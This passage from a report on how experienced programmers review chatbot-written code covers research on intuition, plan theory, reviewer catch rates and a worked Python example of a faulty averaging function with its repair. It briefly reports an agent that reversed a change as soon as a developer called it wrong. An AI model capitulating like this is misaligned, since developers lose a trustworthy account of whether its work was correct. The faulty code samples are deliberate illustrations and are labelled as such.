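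Both kinds of violation changed the brain's electrical signals, implausible meanings after 300 to 500 milliseconds and broken rules after 500 to 800. People who knew Python better reacted more strongly to broken rules, but no more strongly to implausible meanings.

A reader can therefore react to a bad line well before being able to explain it. But the reaction that grew with expertise was to code that Python would have reported as an error anyway. The test of meaning depended on ordinary associations between words, which can be irrelevant to what a program does. The faulty rainfall line, `total = total + count`, follows Python's rules and uses sensible names, so neither test covered this kind of fault. *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* (Ikutani, Kubo and colleagues, 2021), a brain-scanning study, identified seven brain regions where the handling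 of code was closely related to expertise. It supports the general claim that skill changes how people process code, but it doesn't show which faults they notice.

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared perplexity with recordings of programmers' brains as they read short passages of code known to confuse people. The brain response associated with confusion tended to be stronger for the passages with higher perplexity.

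If code that is improbable to a model also tends to surprise people, then a chatbot's code should contain relatively few surprises, even when it is wrong, because a chatbot builds its answers mostly from likely tokens. The researchers didn't test this, and a likely sequence of tokens can still add up to an odd program. But the possibility is a good reason to doubt that a sense trained on human mistakes will work equally well on a chatbot's.

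### When a hunch deserves trust

Psychologists have asked the same question about many other professions. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying experts whose intuition worked, such as firefighters. They expected to disagree when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopted a definition from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess players, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". One of their examples is nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature.

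People can develop this kind of skill only when their environment contains reliable cues and they have enough opportunity to learn them, which includes finding out whether they were right. Long-range political forecasters lack reliable cues because the events they try to predict are too complex. Firefighters have both the cues and the opportunity to learn them, at least for ordinary fires.

Programming mostly meets the requirement for reliable cues, because the rules of a language are fixed and code doesn't change while someone reads it. A loop that reads outside its list is wrong today for the same reason it was ten years ago. But some faults leave no cue in the code. The `average_rating` function in the previous section divided a sum by a count, as the standard plan for an average requires. It was wrong only because the user wanted every review to count equally, so familiarity with averages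 would make the function look more convincing.

Tidiness has become a less reliable sign that code is correct now that chatbots write so much of it. Readers who trust tidy code learned to do so by reading code written by people.

Opportunities to learn vary even more. A programmer who forgets an import finds out within seconds, and one whose code fails a test may find out within minutes. But a missing case may cause no trouble until somebody enters an unusual value months later. A security hole may never come to light, or an attacker may find it after the reviewer has left the company. Over-engineering makes work for whoever has to change the program, who is often not the person who approved it. Even a reviewer with twenty years of experience can therefore have had little practice at spotting these last three kinds of fault.

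Reviewers can even learn the wrong lesson from code review. Kahneman and Klein describe "wicked" environments, where feedback misleads people. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by touching their tongues, without handwashing between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A reviewer who sends back every unfamiliar piece of code can be misled in a similar, less severe way. The rewritten code works, which seems to justify the objection, but nobody finds out whether the original worked too.

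An expert's intuition can therefore be good for one part of a job and poor for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at judging signs of fraud. A programmer's hunch about a loop probably deserves more trust than their hunch about a security hole or an unfamiliar trade convention.

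A hunch based on skill may feel the same as a guess. Kahneman and Klein found no reliable inner sign that separates the two, and people often feel confident because the information they have fits together well, even when it is poor. Code that follows every convention can produce this confidence because it fits together very well. They advise ignoring the strength of the feeling and asking whether the person has had a real chance to learn this kind of judgement.

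### When familiar patterns hide a fault

If plans help people find faults, people who use plans more should find more faults. Davies tested something close to this with 72 students who had at least 18 months of experience programming in Basic. Half were computer science students who had taken a course in program design, which taught them to break a problem into parts. The other half studied finance, accountancy or engineering and had no design training.

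Each program contained two faults, and the students had less than a minute and a half to find them. Davies used three kinds of fault: small slips such as a typing mistake, faults that sent the program to the wrong line, and plan faults such as a missing check on the input or a change to the wrong variable. The faulty line in the rainfall code at the start of this section is one of Davies's.

The students with design training found and corrected 56% of the faults overall, about the same as the 54% for the others. But the trained students did better on plan faults and worse on the rest. They also made better use of colours that marked which lines belonged to the same plan. Their training seems to have changed where they looked without making them better at finding faults in general. Davies drew the "rather disturbing" conclusion that design training could be a disadvantage if plan faults are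 less common than other faults in real programs.

Davies didn't assign students to the course at random, and people who choose computer science may differ from accountancy students in other ways. All the students knew how many faults to look for, which a reviewer never does. The time limit may also have forced them to choose what to check, though a reviewer reading a large change has to do the same.

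A familiar pattern can also hide a fault that belongs to it. Lister, Simon and colleagues (2006), in *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, discuss an exam question built on code like this, translated here from Java:

```python
first = [1, 2, 4, 7]
second = [1, 2, 5, 7]
i = len(first) - 1
j = len(second) - 1
count = 0
while i > 0 and j > 0:
    if first[i] == second[j]:
        count = count + 1
        i = i - 1
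        j = j - 1
    elif first[i] < second[j]:
        j = j - 1
    else:
        i = i - 1
```

The task is to find the final value of `count`, which is 2. An experienced reader soon sees that the code works backwards through two sorted lists and counts the numbers they share. The lists share 1, 2 and 7, which suggests an answer of 3. But the loop stops as soon as either position reaches 0, the first position in a Python list, so it never compares the 1s at the start of the two lists.

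In an earlier study of 615 students in seven countries, 65% answered correctly and 21% chose 3. Most students seem to have traced the code step by step without working out what it was for. Lister and colleagues showed the question to academics, who often made the same mistake. The researchers then asked eight computing teachers to think aloud as they solved it. Five recognised what the code was doing, but two of those five missed the early stop.

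Eight people are too few to establish how often experts make this mistake. They were also asked for the code's result, not whether the code was right, and a teacher looking for a fault might have checked the ends of the lists. But it is clear enough how the mistake happens. Once readers recognise the code's purpose, they can work out the answer from that and stop reading. The `> 0` should be `>= 0`, a difference of one character in a line that otherwise looks exactly as they expect.

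Tracing the loop by hand takes longer and doesn't show what the code is for, but it produces the right answer if the reader is careful. Lister and colleagues also mention an older experiment by Beth Adelson in which experts did better on typical tasks with well-written code, but novices sometimes did better on unnatural tasks. Beginners have to read the code itself because they haven't yet learned what to expect.

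### What survives of the plan theory

In its strongest form, the theory is that experts are better programmers because they have more and better plans. Davies objected that this argument is partly circular, because researchers often measured skill by testing whether people recalled or produced plans, and then used plans to explain the skill. When Davies measured fault-finding separately, the students who used plans more had no overall advantage.

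Skilled programmers also probably don't all rely on plans to the same degree. Davies describes an earlier experiment, by David Gilmore and Thomas Green, in which colouring the plans in a program helped experienced Pascal programmers find faults but did little for Basic programmers. Gilmore and Green thought the language was responsible, because plans are harder to see in Basic. But in Davies's experiment everyone used Basic, and the students with design training did benefit from the colours. What people had learned about design affected what they saw, not just their language or how long they had been programming.

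Long employment doesn't guarantee expertise either. In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) recorded 16 programmers from one organisation thinking aloud as they looked for a fault in a sales report program. All 16 programmed for a living, but Vessey classed half as experts and half as novices, based on how well they took in the program as meaningful chunks. The experts moved through the program smoothly and kept the whole system in mind, while the novices tended to go back over the same places and switch direction. Since Vessey used smoothness to form the groups, that difference between them proves little, but the study does show that working professionals varied in how smoothly they debugged.

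A more modest version of the theory holds up well. People with practice read code in larger units and expect certain lines to follow from others, so an unexpected line can slow them down before they have worked out why. A programmer's unease is therefore worth investigating, even if experts don't all use the same plans or find more faults of every kind.

The evidence doesn't support treating a lack of unease as a sign that code is correct. The duplicate checker at the start of this report followed a standard plan for lists in ascending order. An expert who remembers that the plan requires this order will look for a line that sorts the list and notice that there isn't one. An expert who only recognises a familiar way to find duplicates may miss the omission.

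## From suspicion to proof, with a worked example

A hunch that code is wrong is a reason to look harder, but proving it takes a counterexample. Experienced programmers usually find one by deciding what a good answer would look like, comparing the chatbot's answer with it, and looking for an input where the difference matters. Then they repair the code, simplify it or throw it away.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole. In their published study plan, *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear how professionals judge such code. The steps below combine habits that other researchers observed or asked about. Their studies are good evidence that professionals have these habits, but weaker evidence that working this way catches faults.

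### A constructed example

In this constructed example, a shop owner asks a chatbot for the average value of completed orders. The day's list is `[40, 60, 0, None]`. The 0 is a free order, which still counts as completed. `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, is a failed payment. That leaves three completed orders worth 100 in total, so the right answer is 100/3, or 33.33. The chatbot writes this:

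```python
class OrderStatistics:
    """Robust statistics for completed orders."""

    def __init__(self, orders, precision=2, strict=False):
        self.orders = orders
        self.precision = precision
        self.strict = strict

    def average(self):
        """Return the average value of completed orders."""
        try:
            valid = [t for t in self.orders if t]
            total = sum(valid)
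            count = len(self.orders)
            return round(total / count, self.precision)
        except Exception:
            return 0.0
```

It also offers a demonstration with the list `[40, 60]`, for which the code correctly returns 50.

### Form an expectation before reading

An expert would first decide roughly what the code should contain. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud during 25 real reviews. In 23, the reviewer started with background such as the title and description of the change. Reviewers often pictured the solution they expected, and sometimes an ideal one, and compared the code with it. One reviewer read in a title that a change added a counter, guessed that it would count events per request and log the result, and found that the code did this.

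For the shop, an expert might expect one function of about five lines that drops failed payments, adds up the rest and divides by how many are left. They should also expect a specific result, 33.33, which they can work out by hand because the list is short.

Several of the reviewers said it saved time to agree on a solution with the author beforehand. With a chatbot, the request has to take the place of that agreement. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Some passages had labels that called them AI-generated and quoted a prompt. Of the fourteen people who said they used the prompt, only seven checked the code against it, while the others used it just to understand what the code was for.

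A request can also be incomplete. "Completed orders" doesn't settle whether a free order counts, so the reviewer has to ask the owner. There is little point in going on without an answer, because the reviewer can tell from the code what it does but not whether the owner wants that.

Sometimes it makes sense to skip the review. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. One was happy to let an agent work freely on a prototype for a demonstration. Another, whose code was part of a larger system, approved every line. The shop's average is a small calculation, but it is worth checking properly if the owner uses it to set prices.

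### Compare the size and shape

The expert expected about five lines and got 15, along with a class and two options. A class bundles data with the functions that work on it, which can be useful in a large program but is a lot of structure for one division.

Many developers now look for this kind of excess. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. When a change contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% paid more attention to whether it was needlessly large or complex, and only 7% reviewed it roughly as usual. A game developer in the study by Khojah and colleagues gave a good reason for the difference. A person who writes something strangely complex has gone to some trouble over it and probably had a reason, while the same code from an AI system just looks strange.

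But suspicion doesn't necessarily make people read more carefully. All the code in that experiment was human-written, and other participants saw each labelled passage without its label. People spent longer looking at a passage when it had the label, up to 60% longer for a complex 25-line passage. Their eyes still moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which suggests they read it no more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many people found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

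It is more useful to ask whether the task needs each part. One of the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* looks at the opening line of every function before submitting code and asks whether that function is necessary. A reviewer could ask the same about the class here. It might be needed if the shop's other software expects one, so its presence is a reason to read further before deciding whether to reject the code.

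### Mark what is unnecessary and what is missing

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed that reviewers mostly read small changes from top to bottom. With larger changes, some reviewed the easy parts first, while others started at the core of the change and followed the data from there. The core of the shop's code is the division, `total / count`, so that is a good place to start.

The standard programming plan for an average divides a total by the number of items it includes. Here `total` comes from the orders in `valid`, the filtered list, but `count` is the length of the whole list. This mismatch is the most serious smell in the code.

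The filter looks wrong too. In Python, `if t` keeps a value only if it counts as true, and neither 0 nor `None` does. The code therefore drops free orders along with failed payments. An expert who expected to see `is not None` would probably stop at this line.

The error handler in the last two lines returns 0.0 whatever goes wrong, so an error looks the same as a day when every order was free. The code also stores the `strict` option but never uses it. Finally, the code has no rule for what the average should be if every payment failed. For `[None, None]`, the filter removes both values, the total is 0 and the code returns 0.0, again as if every order had been free.

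An expert might be confident enough about the mismatched count to correct it straight away. In unfamiliar code, it is safer to investigate further first, because an odd line may have a purpose the reader hasn't found yet.

### Check that unfamiliar names exist

This code calls only `sum`, `len` and `round`, which all come with Python, so the reviewer has nothing to look up. If it had used a function called `robust_mean` from a package the reviewer had never heard of, the reviewer would first need to find its official documentation. An agent can also invent names within a project. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* had seen agents mention classes that weren't in the code. Another admitted that they usually had to trust the model when it used an unfamiliar library.

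A missing name is a good reason to stop and ask for a new answer, since the rest of the code may depend on it. Programmers have to check a package's name before installing it, in case the name belongs to malware. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use agents, and two of them refused packages the agent tried to install.

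People who review code carefully don't always review an agent's actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who closely reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as going online or running a destructive command, without a close look. So did 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Build a counterexample and run it

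A good counterexample usually comes from a particular suspicion. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), ten programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions, which are lines stating what must be true of a function's result. They called an assertion wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, the example confirmed a judgement they had already reached by comparing conditions, following the logic or using intuition.

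Each smell in the shop's code suggests a different input to test. If the count wrongly includes failed payments, a list with a failed payment and no free order should show it. For `[40, 60, None]`, the right answer is 50, but the code divides 100 by 3 and returns 33.33, which proves that it has a fault.

To test the filter, the reviewer can try `[40, 60, 0]`. The code returns 33.33, which is correct. Dropping a zero doesn't change the total, and the count still includes the free order because it uses the whole list. The filter is a code smell, but it doesn't make the average wrong in this version.

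The owner's list, `[40, 60, 0, None]`, gives 25.00 instead of 33.33. This also proves the code is faulty, but the shorter lists make it clearer which line is responsible.

To test the handler, the reviewer can enter one value as text, as in `[40, 60, "75"]`. Python can't add text to a number, so the calculation fails and the code returns 0.0. The specification doesn't cover this case, but the owner almost certainly doesn't want 0.0. No input will show that the class is unnecessary, because that is a matter of design.

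The chatbot's demonstration couldn't have revealed any of this. `[40, 60]` contains no free orders, failed payments or text, so the total and the count happen to cover the same orders.

Many people check code mainly by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected accounts from scientists who program. Their most common check was to run the code and look at the output, followed by reading the code. Some developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* likewise took passing tests as proof that an agent's code was correct, though several added that this depends on having good tests.

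One counterexample proves the code is faulty, but it helps to try the others before changing anything, because fixing one fault can turn a harmless code smell into another fault.

### What happens after a complaint

Suppose the owner notices that 25.00 is too low and tells the chatbot only that the average is wrong. A plausible response is to change one line:

```python
            count = len(valid)
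```

The total and the count now cover the same orders, so the most obvious smell is gone. But `valid` leaves out the free order, so the average for the owner's list becomes 100/2, or 50.00, which is too high where the earlier result was too low. The filter, which did no harm before, causes this new fault.

| Orders | Right answer | First version | After the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[40, 60]` | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
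| `[40, 60, None]` | 50.00 | 33.33 | 50.00 |
| `[40, 60, 0]` | 33.33 | 33.33 | 50.00 |
| `[40, 60, 0, None]` | 33.33 | 25.00 | 50.00 |

A reviewer who checked the second version only with `[40, 60, None]`, the list that exposed the first fault, would conclude that the repair had worked.

A strong current chatbot might well correct both lines, particularly if the owner had explained what 0 means, but a vague complaint gives it little to work with. *FeedbackEval* (2025), a benchmark for repairing code, found that models succeeded 57.9% of the time when given the results of a failing test. In one of its examples, a program passed an unnecessary value to a function. The failing test's message identified the mismatch and the model fixed it, while a vague instruction led only to a superficial change that still failed. The owner would therefore do better to write that `[40, 60, 0, None]` should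 give 33.33 because 0 is a free order and `None` is a failed payment.

A chatbot's agreement that it made a mistake is weak evidence that the code is wrong. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), researchers observed 19 professional developers using an agent on 33 real tasks. One developer lost confidence in the agent because it would undo a change as soon as the developer called it wrong. Another got better results by asking whether a change might have bad consequences, without suggesting an answer.

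### Repair, simplify or discard

The smallest correct repair changes two lines. The filter becomes `if t is not None`, and the count becomes `len(valid)`. Changing only the filter still gives 25.00 on the owner's list, and changing only the count gives 50.00. This repair makes sense if other software already uses the class, though the reviewer should remove the handler as well.

If nothing else uses the class, it is easier to write the function the expert expected in the first place:

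```python
def average_completed(orders):
    completed = [value for value in orders if value is not None]
    if not completed:
        return None
    return sum(completed) / len(completed)
```

This gives the right answer for every list in the table. It still has one safeguard, against dividing by zero, because a day without completed orders could easily happen. In that case it returns `None`, so the owner can tell such a day from one on which every order was free, but the owner should confirm that choice. If a value is text, the program stops with an error message that points to the problem.

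Professionals disagree about whether they or the agent should make the corrections. Nine of the developers whom Huang and colleagues watched were working within their own expertise and carefully reviewed every change. Five then asked the agent for revisions, partly to keep everything in the same conversation. The other four edited the code themselves, and one said this saved having to explain everything again later.

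Editing by hand can also spare developers a full review of the code. Several developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* felt they had to review everything again after each fix the agent made, because it might have changed something else. For a two-line correction, explaining the problem and rereading the code can easily take longer than typing the fix.

People seem reluctant to start over. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, 52% of the prompts requesting code changes asked the agent to refine earlier changes. The developers rejected only 10% of the agent's changes and went back to an earlier point in the conversation on 15% of tasks. One developer thought that going back or explaining the task in more detail would often be better than continuing to ask for fixes.

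These developers succeeded on 11 of the 14 tasks where they wrote some code by hand, compared with 5 of the other 15 tasks that counted. This doesn't show that writing code by hand caused the success, since they may have stepped in when a solution was already close. The researchers had also told them to use the agent as much as possible, and most were new to it.

Discarding an answer makes most sense when the approach doesn't suit the task, when a second repair brings back an old fault, or when the reviewer still can't explain what the code does, though there is no firm rule. An expert could write the shop's function in a couple of minutes, so it isn't worth spending long on repairs. A change of several hundred lines may justify more effort, but each round of fixes takes longer to check.

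### How much of this professionals actually do

Even experienced programmers don't follow the whole procedure every time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the developers said they read every line of generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. On tasks with usable screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Today's models are much better, so the acceptance rate is probably out of date.

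In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, developers looked at the changed lines after 67% of the responses that changed code, but read the agent's explanation after only 31%. That preference seems sensible, since the comment in the shop's code describes exactly what the owner asked for and so wouldn't reveal the mistake.

People also read less of the code when they don't know the field. In the study by Huang and colleagues, three developers working on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead. They watched its decisions and the program's behaviour closely but didn't necessarily read the code. One scientist in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* wrote of a growing program that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it".

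Finding a fault also tends to take longer than missing one. The researchers who ran the think-aloud sessions on assertions also ran an experiment with 86 programmers. Those who rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. These differences soon add up when an agent writes hundreds of lines at a time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' output.

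## How often experienced reviewers catch the fault

Experienced programmers miss a lot of what is wrong in a chatbot's work. In one controlled experiment from 2026, programmers caught about half of the wrong statements that a model had written about short functions. In another, they found two thirds of the faults in code they hadn't seen before, although they knew it had faults. Years of experience didn't help in either experiment, but in the second, people who rated themselves as skilled programmers did much better.

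### Judging statements about code

The lower score comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, by Zhanna Kaufman and three colleagues. All 86 participants could read Python, and two thirds were professional developers. They read short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result. Older OpenAI models had written the assertions. Participants had to assume that each function worked and decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

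One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. Here is one of the assertions about it, with clearer names:

```python
assert result == sorted([value for value in first
                         if value in second and result.count(value) == 1])
```

The assertion goes through the first list and keeps every value that is also in the second. If the lists are `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the right result is `[1]`, but the assertion keeps both 1s and requires `[1, 1]`. The end of the second line counts repeats in the result, which has none, so it doesn't protect against them as it appears to. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion about the same function accepted it.

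The description of `common` included two worked examples. The wrong assertion passes both because neither has a repeated value in its first list, so anyone who checked the assertion against those examples would have felt more confident in it without good reason.

Across all 26 functions, participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took longer to catch a wrong assertion than to accept one, but spent about the same time on correct assertions whether or not they judged them correctly.

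These programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, which means they caught 49% of the wrong ones. They did a little better than guessing, since someone tossing a coin would accept correct and wrong assertions equally often.

The participants didn't accept every assertion. For a function called `match_parens`, 82% caught the wrong assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. About 14 people judged each assertion on average, so the results for single functions are rough. The overall gap is more reliable, although Kaufman and colleagues noticed it only in the early results of an experiment planned to study explanatory comments.

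### What gets past a reviewer

A reviewer's catch rate doesn't directly show how much of the accepted work is wrong. That also depends on how much was wrong to begin with. As an illustration, suppose a reviewer with the rates above judges 100 items, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct items | 59.2 | 20.8 |
| 20 wrong items | 10.2 | 9.8 |

The reviewer accepts 69.4 items, of which 10.2 are wrong. Review therefore reduces the share of wrong items from 20% to 14.7%, but the reviewer also sends back about a quarter of the correct items.

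In general, if *w* is the share of items that are wrong, *a* the chance of accepting a correct item and *m* the chance of accepting a wrong one, the share of wrong items among those accepted is:

*wm* / (*wm* + (1 − *w*)*a*)

If *m* were 10% instead of 51%, the result would be 3.3%. Requiring a second reviewer to approve everything would lower the result from 14.7% to 10.6%, but only if the two reviewers made mistakes independently. The results for `common` suggest that they often wouldn't, because nearly everyone who saw the same wrong assertion believed it.

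These rates are for short logical statements, so 14.7% is not an estimate of the fault rate of reviewed chatbot code. But the calculation shows why a check by an experienced developer can be less reassuring than it seems.

### Whether experience helps

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice at writing assertions predicted accuracy. This counts against the popular claim that experience helps, but the sample was poorly suited to testing it. The average age was 27, the oldest participant was 42, and most participants had one to ten years of programming experience. The study therefore provides very little evidence about people who have reviewed code for twenty years.

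The researchers also listened to ten other programmers thinking aloud as they judged 50 assertions. In 12 of their answers, the programmers used intuition, judging at least partly by how the assertion seemed, without working it out. Seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

That result may make hunches look worse than they are, since people might fall back on intuition when a question is hard. One programmer in this group thought an assertion sounded correct and said, "I can't think of how I'm not right". Feeling that nothing is wrong is different from an expert's unease at an odd line. Another programmer felt that an assertion didn't look right and then worked through an example to check, which is the better way to use a hunch.

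The ten programmers got 78% of their answers right. People in the main experiment would have averaged about 56% on the same five functions with the same mix of correct and wrong assertions. Nine of the ten programmers had more than five years of experience, which may have helped. But they also had an accurate comment beside every assertion, and having to explain themselves may have made them more careful.

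Better evidence that skill matters comes from Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, who tested people on whole pieces of code. Their 35 participants ranged from undergraduates to professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot's help, and read only the description of a third. The experimenter then put four small faults into each program the participant had made, and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. One type of fault turned an "else if" into an "if". In Python, the result might look like this:

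```python
if score >= 90:
    grade = "A"
if score >= 80:
    grade = "B"
```

A score of 95 first gets an A and then a B. With `elif` on the third line, it would keep the A.

Participants had to find the faults by reading, without running anything:

| Code | Faults found | Average time | Marks placed on correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Made with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
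| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Before the experiment, participants rated their own programming skill from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with 37% less time per fault found, so someone who chose 4 took about 40% as long as someone who chose 2.

By contrast, each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per fault. Oertel and colleagues estimated the two effects together, so among people who rated themselves equally skilled, those with longer careers were somewhat slower. The study had only 35 participants, so I would not make much of this result, but it agrees with Vessey's finding that programmers with the same job can differ widely in how well they understand a program.

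The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. A wrong assertion is a dense logical claim of a kind most programmers seldom read, and the participants didn't know how many to expect. The faults planted in the Java programs broke familiar patterns, and everyone was looking for them, so the task favoured people who know those patterns well. Neither experiment included a fault like the one in `average_rating`, where the code correctly solves a different problem from the one it was meant to solve.

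*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research, separate from these two experiments, which found that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output is concentrated among experienced developers. The popular claim therefore has some support, but more for skill than for years of experience.

### Writing as a check on understanding

Even skilled programmers may find it harder to judge code than to write it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that a programmer who doesn't understand a system will usually fail to make a change to it work, which exposes the misunderstanding. But a reviewer who receives a finished change from a chatbot, with its automatic tests already passing, can approve it while mistakenly believing they understand it.

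The reviewer then has to judge their own understanding, which people often do badly. Spinellis cites experiments in which students overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers and photocopiers. Spinellis concludes that programmers need to understand a system better when working with a chatbot than without one.

In the Java experiment, people found more faults in code they had written by hand than in code they had made with a chatbot. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in the handwritten code, compared with 34% for the chatbot code. Five participants thought their own mistakes while programming had taught them where to look. Ten admitted they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially, and one of them had stopped as soon as the tests passed.

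Writing code yourself doesn't catch every fault. The student who wrote Soloway's rainfall program presumably understood both of its loops, and it still accepted negative numbers. Reviewers of human code didn't write it either, but they could question the person who did. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, reports that they commonly complain about losing that author, because reviewers have to reconstruct the intention behind the code before they can judge it.

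A reviewer can also check their understanding by predicting what the code will return for a particular input and then running it. A wrong prediction exposes a misunderstanding, much as a failed attempt at writing does.

In the Java experiment, each extra point that participants gave their own understanding of a program went with about 20% less time per fault, so their ratings were somewhat informative. On these tasks, using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added only 30 seconds to the search for faults, though people also found fewer faults. Several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs, but the experiment didn't test this.

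Spinellis also infers that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty code. People who rated their own skill higher did better, which fits that view, but the results on assertions don't support it.

### Looking longer without reading more closely

Knowing that code came from a chatbot may not make reviewers more careful. In an eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, participants with an average of seven years' experience looked longer at passages labelled as AI-generated but apparently read them no more closely.

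Many participants nevertheless believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. Twelve also said they had changed what they looked for, though not all in the same way. A test manager who trusted AI expected sound logic and poor style, and so focused mostly on style. Participants who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. In their policies, employers typically asked for extra care with AI-generated code without saying what that involved, so everyone worked out their own approach.

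One of the labelled passages was a function much like this one:

```python
def to_kelvin(degrees, is_difference=False):
    """Turn a Celsius reading into Fahrenheit."""
    if is_difference:
        return degrees
    return degrees if is_difference else degrees + 273.15
```

The comment names the wrong temperature scale, and the last line repeats a check that the function has already made. Both are code smells, but the function's results are correct. A reviewer could spend a long time on the function and notice both problems without getting any closer to finding a fault elsewhere in the file.

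The extra time may still have helped on other passages. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more faults.

Labels had a similar effect in a study of ordinary bug fixes. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed Java changes labeled as high or low priority. The labels affected how long the students spent and how highly they rated the code's quality, but not whether they accepted the changes. The students didn't report that the labels influenced their decisions.

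### Why the smell fades

Faults in chatbot code are hard to catch partly because the code lacks many of the signs that reveal human mistakes. The clearest example is that comments explaining the code may not help people judge it. Kaufman and colleagues found that even accurate comments made no significant difference to how well people judged the assertions, although they had expected comments to help. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, though that difference could be due to chance.

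Comments also seem to influence both experts and novices. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers a JavaScript problem and then showed them an AI-generated solution, with or without comments. The comments affected how much of the solution people adopted, whatever their expertise, so experience didn't make people indifferent to presentation. The result doesn't show that anybody accepted a fault, since adopting a good solution is sensible.

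Sometimes the faulty line looks better than the correct one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the language Rust. One of the faults that turned up was in the first of these lines, and the second is the repair:

```rust
pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
Box::leak(pipe).close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
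```

The first line closes a channel that carries data between programs. It reads naturally, and the compiler accepted it. But the channel finishes closing slightly later, after Rust has already freed its memory. The program goes on using that memory and then tries to free it again. The corrected line tells Rust not to free the memory automatically, but it contains the word "leak", which programmers normally use for a fault in which a program never gives memory back. A reader judging by how the code looks would therefore be more likely to question the correct line than the faulty one.

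Omissions are hard to notice because there is no odd line to stop at, but they are much easier to find when the reader has a list of requirements. In the study of assertions, people did best on the function `any_int`, where they caught 75% of the wrong assertions and recognised 82% of the correct ones. The programmers who thought aloud could compare the assertion with the description one condition at a time, and one of them noticed that it never required the numbers to be integers. Without such a list, the reader has to recall the missing condition, which is difficult in an unfamiliar field.

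### Automation bias

Automation bias could make reviewers miss more faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Research in fields such as aviation has also found that people overlook problems that an automated system doesn't flag. A code reviewer might similarly check the lines the chatbot wrote without considering whether it had left any out.

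It is less clear how much automation bias contributes to the missed faults in code. Kaufman and colleagues suggest it as one explanation for their results, but they had no human-written assertions for comparison. Their other explanation is that finding an error takes more mental effort than confirming a correct statement, which would also apply to human-written assertions. The eye-tracking results are evidence against automation bias, since the AI label made people spend more time on the code.

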